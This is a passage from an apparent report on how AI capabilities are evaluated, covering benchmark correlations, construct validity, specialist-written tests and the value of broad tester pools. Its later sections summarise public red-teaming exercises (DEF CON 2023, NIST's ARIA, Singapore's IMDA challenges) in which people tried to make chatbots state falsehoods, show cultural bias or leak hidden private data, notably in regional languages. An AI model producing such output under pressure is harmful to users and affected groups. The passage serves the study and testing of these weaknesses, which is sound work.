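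To interpret these numbers, Sharma and colleagues simulated exams that measured only one ability. The lowest of the four correlations averaged 0.82 in the simulations, so the observed 0.81 is about what a single ability would produce. In another check, however, models' rankings in different subjects agreed less than the simulations predicted. The median correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.68 in the simulations, and fewer than 1% of simulated exams gave a figure that low. The researchers conclude that the subject labels do not correspond to separate abilities, though there may be smaller differences between subjects.

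### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models would get much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Epoch considers this weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

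Which of the two explanations is right matters for broad testing. In a deep world, a few scores would predict an ability that nobody has tested. In a contingent world, they would predict only the abilities that developers had been improving at a similar pace, and predictions could be far off for an ability that nobody, or only one developer, was working on.

Part of the agreement between tests comes from comparing very weak models with very strong ones. A model from 2025 outscores one from 2019 on nearly every test, just as sixteen-year-olds outscore six-year-olds in nearly every school subject, and this raises the correlation between any two tests. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of results from open models seemed to be a stand-in for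 model size.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of time by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. After the adjustment, the first factor's share of the variance that the tests had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so small a sample the drop could be due to chance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

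A large shared component therefore remains after these corrections, so it isn't just an effect of progress over time. The adjustment may even remove too much, since newer models really are better. But the component's size seems to depend on the period. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but if the change is real, it is what one would expect when developers stop improving everything by the same method.

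### What correlations leave out

A correlation compares models with one another and does not show what any of them can do. Halving every history score in the made-up table would not change the correlations between the tests, but the best model would get 35% instead of 70%. Epoch AI partly solves this by publishing a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. However, it needs results from many models on a benchmark to draw the curve. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. Their method can save an evaluator from running a test on the next model, but, like the forecasts of benchmark scores, it covers only tests that somebody has already written and used. The case for broad evaluation is mostly about the work of writing those tests and running them on the first models.

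The analysis cannot detect abilities that do not vary between models. Suppose the table had a fourth test, on planning laboratory experiments, and all four models scored zero, or all four scored 100. The test would add no variance, so the two components would still explain 88% and 12%. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers, raises this objection and argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities stays much the same over time. AI models change every few months, and an ability that every model lacks this year may distinguish them next year.

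In the Humanity's Last Exam study, Sharma and colleagues had to drop 85 of the 513 questions because all 29 models got them wrong, and such questions give no information about how the models differ. Dropping them was correct for the study's purpose. But if a new model began to answer some of them correctly, that would be the clearest sign that it could do something its predecessors couldn't.

Studies may also find few underlying abilities because the tests they use are too similar. If specialists in one field write most of the benchmarks, scores may correlate because those specialists had similar ideas about what to ask. The ADeLe Team points out that Burnell and colleagues found three abilities, Epoch found two and another study found only one. It attributes the differences to both the changing models and the narrow range of tests, and says Epoch's tests were mostly about reasoning and mathematics.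 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. It treats this as a limitation of current evaluation, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added human results to data like Epoch's. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can order both groups correctly. Four axes, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests, predicted held-out scores much better than one. The evidence is thin because only 6% of the possible scores existed. The researchers had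 to build in assumptions about which test-takers should be stronger, and even then four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently. Still, adding people revealed a dimension that comparing models only with each other had mostly hidden.

New kinds of test can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to see whether models improve with experience, and reported that they seem to struggle. Epoch has also suggested testing the deep and contingent explanations directly, by checking whether scores on an unusual skill that developers have not trained for follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual.

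Chess is a rough example of an exception. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well, unlike GPT-4, which any general measure would have ranked higher. The prompt format probably explains part of the difference.

### Jagged performance

Average scores also hide failures on individual tasks. A model may answer one request perfectly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a very similar one, a pattern that people call jagged intelligence. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as an information problem, because users know roughly how good a model is on average but not where it is weak.

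Gans imagines tasks as points along a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model has learned, and between pylons it has to interpolate, so the planks sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

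$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

In the full model, the learned tasks fall at random along a line. If $a$ and $b$ are the distances from a new task to the nearest learned tasks on either side, the variance of the model's error is $ab/(a+b)$, which is largest in the middle of a gap. The gap that contains a randomly chosen new task is on average twice as long as the average gap, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox.

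Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling up a model improves its overall reliability without making it more even. A user who could see the pylons would cross only the short spans, and might get a lot of value from the bridge even though nobody should cross it without seeing them.

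This is a theoretical argument, and Gans measured no real model. The paradox also depends on the benchmark counting every gap equally. If its questions matched the mix of tasks users bring, its average would be right, though users still could not tell from it which tasks to avoid. Jaggedness does not refute the findings about components either. A benchmark score averages hundreds of questions, so unevenness between questions largely cancels out before anyone calculates a correlation. Two models can therefore have almost identical scores on every benchmark and fail on different questions.

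### Choosing the abilities in advance

The ADeLe Team thinks it is inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and that their performance is jagged. Its alternative, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), starts with 18 capabilities, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for each one, which the team uses to rate how much of that capability a question demands. The team then profiles a model by working out how its success rate falls as each demand rises. It compares this profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

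The team tested this on 15 models, using kinds of task it had left out when building the profiles. It measured the chance that the method rates a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the model. The team also used ADeLe to check 14 benchmarks. Nine scored zero for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. One of the nine was LSAT, which shares its name with the American law school admission test.

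Abilities that are defined beforehand can be measured even when models don't differ in them. If every model fails the questions that demand a lot of some capability, the profiles show that all of them are weak in it, whereas factor analysis would not reveal this weakness. The team also criticises the Epoch index because its scale shifts whenever the models and benchmarks change.

ADeLe gives only qualified support to broad evaluation, however. It assumes that a moderate number of abilities can describe what all cognitive tasks have in common, which is a milder version of the objection it criticises. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the ADeLe researchers, also co-wrote the 2023 study with Burnell. Any ability the experts left off the list would be missing from every profile. The team acknowledges that the 15 models are now old, and it was writing to persuade others to adopt its method.

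### What a short test set can settle

The evidence supports using a few tests to compare models overall. Five well-chosen benchmarks are probably enough to tell which of two models is generally stronger, or whether the latest version of a model in training has improved. Models released at about the same time are harder to separate because they differ less. Sharma and colleagues found that the multiple-choice questions they studied were much less precise for the strongest models than for average ones.

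A short test set can also show a trend, as long as readers don't put too much weight on the size of each step. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a 15-point gain at one place on the scale need not mean the same as a 15-point gain at another. The distance between scores depends on the modelling assumptions.

A general score gives only a first estimate of how well a model will do in a specific use. Zhu found that several factors explained about 81% of the variation in models' scores on tests of paid professional work, compared with 77% for one general index, but this advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A firm choosing software to process insurance claims might use a general score to draw up a shortlist, but it would still need to try the software on some claims before relying on it.

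General scores are least useful for hazardous abilities and for rare ones, where there are no results from earlier models to predict from. The four-axis study included multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology. Scores on these tests correlated with general scientific knowledge, and the best models did far better than human experts. But the researchers think the tests mainly reward wide recall, so neither the general score nor the hazard test shows whether a model could help somebody carry out a dangerous procedure. Developers may also try to break the correlation between general and hazardous ability. If a developer removes dangerous biology from a model's training data to make the model worse at it than its general ability predicts, only a test of dangerous biology can show whether this has worked.

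## What other disciplines contribute

Testing whether a developer has made a model worse at dangerous biology requires people who understand that biology. Machine-learning specialists can run the test, but they would struggle to write it and might not notice that a convincing answer would fail in the laboratory.

Experts in a subject know which questions about it are worth asking, and they can tell a right answer from one that only sounds right. Psychologists and other measurement specialists can work out what a score means. People who work where a model will be used know what matters there. One person rarely has all of this knowledge, since a virologist, for example, may know nothing about measurement.

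### Questions worth asking

In October 2026 an AI model answered a question that had bothered cryptographers for 25 years, and one of them had offered money for the answer. The question concerned elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind the digital signatures that secure much of the web. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of these curves in 2000. According to the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, the procedure for generating them was supposed to make them verifiably random. The designers took an arbitrary number, called a seed, scrambled it with a function called SHA-1 and used the output to set some of the curve's parameters.

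The scrambling stopped anyone from choosing those parameters directly. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which never explained them. An agency that secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could have kept trying seeds until one produced such a curve.

Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, said in 2015 that he had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, but he had no proof. He died in 2023, the year Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an Anthropic employee then asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from, without giving it any hints. The model set the joke sentence aside and guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It compared 34 variants with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bits of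 every 32-bit block were zero, a known trait of a generator called lrand48. The odds of this happening by chance were one in 5,810.

The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state from the few bits that survive in each output, and ran the generator backwards to its starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. The program had produced candidate seeds one after another and kept the first that gave a valid curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, that was candidate 1,842 in a run started on 16 August 1997. The model needed less than half an hour.

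Anyone can check the answer without trusting the model, because the researchers published their code, which reproduces all 160 bits of each seed, as news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports. There are about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ possible seeds of that length. Even with 10,000 candidates for each of the roughly 32 million seconds in a year, a generator started from the clock could produce only about $3 \times 10^{11}$ of them. The chance that an unrelated seed would match one of these is roughly $2 \times 10^{-37}$. Valsorda reproduced the result, and the $36,864 bounty went to a non-profit that provides free security certificates for websites.

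The finding makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, though the origin of one other seed and of several related parameters is still unknown. The question is interesting for evaluators because a benchmark author would have been unlikely to include it. Nobody knew the answer, and seeing its importance took knowledge of an old suspicion and of how much depended on these curves. But this is only one case and, like the chess discovery, it became known because the model succeeded.

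Specialists can also turn this kind of knowledge into a benchmark. In 2025 SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, many with images, written by virologists about practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists.

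Earlier tests of hazardous biology mostly measured recall, and they could not show that a model was already better than most specialists at this sort of troubleshooting. The virologists' low average leaves some doubt, because the questions may have been very hard, or some answers may have reflected the habits of particular laboratories. The test also cannot show whether a novice could carry out the model's advice.

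### Telling right answers from plausible ones

A computer can check a seed or a formal proof, but for most work a person has to read the answer and judge it. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2025) gives an example from machine translation. Researchers often paid crowd-workers, people recruited online for small tasks, to rate the output of competing systems. When Freitag and colleagues compared crowd-workers with professional translators in 2021, only the professionals' ratings ranked the systems correctly.

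"Right" here means agreeing with a detailed review of errors by professional translators, so the result shows that crowd-workers did not reproduce careful professional judgement. Anyone who thinks ordinary readers are the proper judges of a translation will find this less persuasive. But a reader who doesn't know the original language cannot tell when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning, and Opitz and colleagues observe that human evaluations have become less reliable as models have become more fluent.

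Automatic scoring can fail in the same way. In a competition between methods for scoring translations, most methods gave too small a penalty when a translation reversed a negation. In a leaflet about medicines, such an error turns "do not take" into "take". The organisers found this by building test sentences around particular linguistic features, so they had to know which features were likely to cause trouble.

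For languages with few speakers or little written material, there may be hardly anyone who can evaluate a model's output. Opitz and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment in which language models learned to translate a language from one linguist's grammar book. The researchers needed a linguist to assess the results. Even the largest models did considerably worse than a linguist who had read the same book.

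Medicine has the largest test of this kind. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 marking criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each conversation has its own criteria, and a language model does the marking. GPT-4o scored 32% and o3 60%. Models did comparatively badly where a good doctor would first ask for missing information. Medical exams could not have shown this, because their questions usually supply all the facts needed. These scores and those from the virology test date from spring 2025, several generations of models ago. OpenAI was also testing its own products, although it published the conversations and criteria so that others could use them.

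### What a score means

Even when a model has answered good questions and competent judges have marked its answers, evaluators still have to decide what its score shows about it. As Kearns puts it, people care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on one mathematics benchmark, because they may ask it to prepare their tax returns or teach their children.

Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, since nobody can observe intelligence or motivation directly. They call such a quality a construct, hence the term construct validity. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, stresses two parts of construct validity. A test should predict how the test-taker will do on later tasks, and it should be valid for the kind of test-taker taking it. Burden gives the example of a dog, which would score zero on an intelligence test that works well for people,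 partly because it cannot read, although dogs plainly have some intelligence.

Burden distinguishes reporting performance from reporting capability. Let $\psi(\pi,\mu)$ be the average result of system $\pi$ on one version $\mu$ of a task, for instance one particular maze. An ordinary benchmark reports the average over whatever mixture of versions $p_M$ its makers chose:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p_M}\left[\psi(\pi,\mu)\right]$$

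Suppose a system solves every maze 5 squares wide, 90% of those 10 squares wide and 20% of those 20 squares wide. On a benchmark with 60% small mazes, 30% medium and 10% large, it scores 89%. On another with the shares of small and large mazes reversed, it scores 49%, although its ability has not changed. A tester who reported that it reliably solves mazes up to about 10 squares wide would say the same after either benchmark, and the report would help someone who has a maze of a particular size to solve.

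*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) discusses a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have sharply raised its measured accuracy without improving the system.

Burnell and colleagues, who include psychologists and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers, recommend that benchmark makers deliberately vary the important features of a problem and label every question with them. In one spatial reasoning benchmark built this way, systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about top and bottom. Burnell and colleagues also want researchers to publish results for each question. An earlier analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues did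 this fully. Researchers can use such results to find systems that succeed for the wrong reason. One image classifier seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses but was relying on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source.

Burden also gives a practical reason to measure how success falls as the demands of a task rise. If a task can vary in ten ways, with five levels of each, it has $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, versions, which is more than anyone will test. Evaluators who understand how each demand affects success can test some of the versions and predict the results on the others.

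This works only if harder tasks really are harder for the machine. Burden asks whether a chess program that beat the world champion but lost to an amateur would be good at chess, and language models often produce similarly inconsistent results. ADeLe's predictions, which rest on the same idea, contained many errors. Burden accepts that testing for capability is harder than reporting a percentage, because the tester needs a good theory of the ability. Many abilities don't have such a theory yet.

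Evaluators also cannot simply copy the methods that psychologists use on people. When social scientists applied them to language models, Kearns argues, they tended to rediscover model size, which has no human equivalent. Computer scientists took size into account but treated benchmark scores as if they contained no errors. Kearns drew on both disciplines to build a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some allowance for error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer scientists' approach did, though this is a modest test from a master's thesis on openly available models.

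### Knowing the setting

A valid measure of a model's ability may not show whether the model will be useful in a particular setting. In *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remark that nobody can say which of the leading models is better without knowing the task. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to learn how people use a system, how they interpret its output and what they do next. They recommend that evaluators agree on the goals of a test with the people affected, then study the system in ordinary use (field testing).

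Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that performed better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers could not easily explain these misses. As an invented example, suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. A radiologist finds 80 of the cancers. The system finds 88 but misses 6 of the radiologist's 80. If the clinic replaces the radiologist with the system, it finds 88 cancers but misses 6 that the radiologist would have found. If it uses both, it finds 94.

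A radiologist or a screening manager would ask whether the clinic has enough staff, since using both readers means recalling more healthy women for further tests. They would also ask whether radiologists will look less carefully once they know that a machine has already checked the scan. If radiologists defer to the machine, the combined total will no longer include the 6 extra cancers. Evaluators would have to watch radiologists use the system to find this out, because a benchmark that scores the system alone would not reveal it.

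Schwartz and colleagues propose a programme of field studies but report no results, so they cannot say how often field testing would change a decision. METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, is better evidence that the setting matters. A clinic that uses a model only to draft appointment letters might reasonably skip field testing.

### What should a test of mathematics measure?

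Experts sometimes reject the purpose of a test in their own field. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that this took thousands of AI agents working in parallel for 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that OpenAI released a 166-page paper with little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give.

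Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agree that AI can now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, but object that companies use such problems as a benchmark when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of bare answers will break this process. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared getting answers this way to being flown to the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

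In the psychologists' terms, they are saying that a test has lost its validity because the test-taker has changed. People could hardly solve a famous problem without understanding it in a new way, so success was good evidence of understanding. A machine can now solve one without necessarily having that understanding or giving it to anyone else. Human tests can also mislead in the other direction, as with Burden's dog, which fails one despite having some intelligence.

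Mathematicians disagree on this. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of colleagues, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems as a means. He counts himself among those whose temperament seems wrong by the declaration's standards.

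Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), arguing that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed before and will change again. Nguyen works for a developer, and Gowers has had free use of OpenAI's models, though the company has never paid him. The dissenters may be a minority, since more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but signatures on an open letter are a poor measure of opinion across a profession.

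Who should decide what the test measures depends on how the result will be used. A government that wants to know whether a model can find long, difficult proofs can take a solved problem as direct evidence, and mathematicians have no special claim to overrule it. If a company says that its model has advanced mathematics, mathematicians are the proper judges. The declaration suggests they might look for a proper write-up that isolates the new method and credits earlier work. A panel of problem-solvers would probably weigh these things differently from a panel drawn from the other end of Gowers's spectrum, so evaluators who consult experts need to say which ones they chose.

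### Can specialists get the best out of a model?

Many specialists have little practice at eliciting a model's capabilities, which is a serious objection to relying on them as evaluators. A tax lawyer who asks one badly worded question and gets nonsense might report that the model cannot do tax law, when the wording may have caused the failure.

A little probability shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it. A tester records a success with probability $e$ if the model has the ability, and with probability $w$ if it lacks the ability but gives a wrong answer that the tester accepts. Then

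$$P(\text{has it} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{e}{e+w} \qquad\qquad P(\text{has it} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1-e}{(1-e)+(1-w)}$$

The figures for $e$ and $w$ below are invented. They represent an engineer who is good at prompting and poor at judging the answers, a specialist with the opposite strengths, and the two working together.

| Tester | $e$ | $w$ | Probability of the ability after a success | Probability of the ability after a failure |
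|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% | 13% |
| Specialist | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
| Both together | 0.90 | 0.02 | 98% | 9% |

The objection is right about failures, because the specialist's failure barely moves the estimate from its starting point of 50%. But a success that the specialist has checked is stronger evidence than one only the engineer has seen. A search for unknown abilities looks for successes, but showing that a model is safe to release relies on failures, so a virologist should not do that prompting alone.

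The objection also applies less to specialists who write tests than to those who probe a model by hand. In the virology test and HealthBench, specialists supplied the questions or the marking criteria, and AI researchers ran the models. In the elliptic curve case, a cryptographer set the problem and a company's staff gave it to the model. Specialists can also learn to prompt, though this takes time.

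Expertise can also make prompting worse. People who knew the history of the NIST curves had had the joke sentence in mind for years, and a cryptographer who told the model to search for it might have misdirected the model. The Anthropic employee asked only where the numbers came from. The model chose the method, wrote the code and tested its own guesses, which suggests that clever prompting may matter less as models get better at planning their own work. But an outside cryptographer could not have asked that model the same question, because Anthropic had not released it.

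## What more testers add, and where the gain stops

An engineer working with a specialist can examine one field well. Covering many fields takes more people, and whoever pays for the testing has to decide how many to recruit and from where. A calculation with invented numbers shows what that decision depends on.

### Counting what testers miss

Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that tester $i$ notices capability $j$. The tester misses it with probability $1-p_{ij}$. If the testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of these probabilities. Adding up over all the capabilities gives the number that a group can expect to miss:

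$$E[\text{missed}] = \sum_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 undiscovered capabilities, 20 in each of 50 fields. Testers mostly find what they know to ask for, so suppose each has a 0.2 chance of noticing any given capability in their own field and a 0.002 chance of noticing any other. A single tester would find about six on average, four in their own field ($20 \times 0.2$) and two elsewhere ($980 \times 0.002$).

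Ten testers from the same field all miss a given capability in that field with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.107$, so on average they find 17.9 of the 20. They all miss a given capability outside the field with probability $0.998^{10} = 0.980$, so on average they find 19.4 of the other 980. The total is about 37.

If the ten testers come from ten different fields, 200 capabilities lie in a field that one of them knows. The group misses each of these with probability $0.8 \times 0.998^{9} = 0.786$, so on average it finds 42.9 of them. It also finds 15.9 of the remaining 800, for a total of about 59. The single-field group does worse because its members notice capabilities in their own field 40 times in total but find only 18 different ones.

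A group of 500 testers from one field is practically certain to find all 20 capabilities in that field. It misses each of the others with probability $0.998^{500} = 0.368$, so it finds about 620 of those and about 640 in all. If the 500 are spread evenly across fields, each field has ten insiders and 490 outsiders. The group then misses each capability with probability $0.8^{10} \times 0.998^{490} = 0.040$ and finds about 960.

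| Testers | Found if all come from one field | Found if spread as evenly as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 59 |
| 50 | 113 | 275 |
| 100 | 198 | 474 |
| 250 | 406 | 799 |
| 500 | 640 | 960 |
| 1,000 | 868 | 998 |

More testers can make up for a lack of breadth, but 500 testers from one field would find only as much as about 160 spread over all the fields. The gain from adding testers also levels off sooner when they are spread evenly. The first 500 find 960 capabilities, and the next 500 add only 39.

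### When the assumptions fail

Nearly everything the single-field group finds depends on the 0.002 chance that a tester notices a capability outside their own field. If that chance were ten times smaller, 500 testers from one field would find 113 capabilities and 500 spread evenly would find 903. If it were ten times larger, both groups would find practically all 1,000, and breadth would add almost nothing. The real chance must vary a lot between capabilities. Almost anybody can notice that a model tells good jokes, but someone who knows no virology is unlikely to notice that it gives good advice on a failed virology experiment.

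The calculation also assumes that testers work independently. Suppose all the insiders in a field know the same standard questions and so notice the same 4 of its 20 capabilities. Each tester is as good as before, but a second insider in a field finds nothing there that the first missed. Five hundred evenly spread testers would then find about 700 capabilities instead of 960, and outsiders would find most of those by luck.

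*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises and found that crowds with limited time mostly pursued risks where success came easily, so the harder ones may have gone untested.

Some capabilities will also go unfound however many testers there are. A model may show an ability only with certain software or after further training, which members of the public can rarely provide. Feffer and colleagues note that, in the cases they studied, crowds could reach the models only by sending requests through an interface, whereas experts sometimes received versions without safeguards. If 100 of the 1,000 capabilities need a set-up that no tester has, the 500 evenly spread testers find 864, and adding more testers cannot raise the total above 900.

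Finally, the calculation gives every capability equal weight. An evaluator who cares mainly about hacking and biology would do better to put most of the testers in those two fields, even though the total would be lower.

### What large public exercises found

In most public exercises, testers have looked for harmful or false output, so the results provide only indirect evidence about discovering capabilities in general. They do show what happens when hundreds of people with different backgrounds test the same models.

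The biggest of these tests took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the groups SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised it, and 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participants chose tasks from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. KQED reported that they could earn 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure or event, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. Austin Carson of SeedAI argued for breadth, telling KQED that people from different backgrounds use language and think about problems differently.

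The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* records 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 results as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702 (42%). According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the organisers' full report, published the following year, found that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into saying untrue things. CyberScoop was harsher, writing that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

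Fewer than 2,244 people could have found that the chatbots of 2023 made things up. Many participants attempted the same tasks, so the 2,702 accepted results include duplicate flaws.

A year later NIST, the American standards institute, piloted a programme called ARIA. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should not reveal.

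NIST tested the applications with a short list of fixed prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them fail, and with field testers who simply used them. Humane Intelligence recruited the red teamers and accepted any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom were organisers, report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled.

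NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10 for three of the applications, where a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but comparing the test methods within each application is informative. People uncovered more risk than the fixed prompts did in the trip planner and the television guide, and in the television guide ordinary users uncovered more than red teamers. For the meal planner, eight fixed prompts uncovered more than either group of people, because their author had already thought of nut allergies, coeliac disease and undercooked meat. When testers already know the hazards, a short list of good questions can uncover more risk than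 a large group of people.

In the pilot's questionnaire, NIST also asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario and, if so, what kind.

Humane Intelligence then invited the 30 highest scorers to test office software at a security conference in October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues say little about what this group found, but the idea is sensible because a large open round can identify the few people who are unusually good at testing. In the invented example, 50 testers, one from each field, find 275 capabilities. If each noticed half the capabilities in their own field instead of a fifth, they would find 547, about as many as 120 ordinary testers.

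### Singapore's nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also working with Humane Intelligence, prioritized breadth. In November 2024 it brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). They looked for cultural bias in four language models, first in English and then in their own languages. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would instead of attacking the model. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

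Before the event, experts from each country chose the biases that worried them most. The Indian group added caste, and the South Korean group added physical appearance. The Vietnamese group chose age, but explained that prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against the young. IMDA had started from a widely used bias test built around English speakers in the United States. That test covers age and physical appearance but not caste, so a team that relied on it alone would have had little reason to ask about caste.

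Human judges accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 results the experts submitted and 1,887 of the 3,104 from the online round, about 60% in each case. Of the experts' accepted results, 69.4% were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but adds that the experts' own language skills influenced the split. It also found that 86.1% of the successes took only one prompt. This is partly because the scoring gave three points for a success with one prompt, one point for a success with three, and none for longer attempts.

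IMDA calculates that the experts each produced about 30 accepted results in half a day, while the online participants, who had 12 days, averaged six. The comparison is loose, because the experts had come to Singapore for the purpose and the online group took part when it suited them, but it suggests that adding a few prepared specialists may help more than adding many casual participants. To stop people from repeating themselves, IMDA gave bonus points for covering several kinds of bias and for original approaches. Organisers can use such points to steer testers away from the easy targets that Feffer and colleagues describe.

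The experts' findings support broad evaluation, but they don't measure how large the benefit was. IMDA did not give the same task to a team of outsiders, so nobody knows how many of the 1,335 results such a team would have missed. The experts also gave each model different prompts, so the results can't be used to rank the four models.

A second edition in 2026 had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether AI applications leaked private data. According to early observations in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), applications tended to leak data sooner in languages they had not been tuned for. This agrees with the 2024 result, and success was easier to judge in the second edition because a participant either extracted the hidden data or did not.

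### The labour of judging

Judging bias was much harder, and IMDA calls it the most difficult part of the 2024 project. Judges had to know each language and culture, and many struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" in borderline cases. In one example, a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant reported this as regional bias, but IMDA points out that many people in India look for a partner from their own region. The share of reports that judges accepted varied widely between countries and languages, so a high count for one country may partly reflect a lenient judge.

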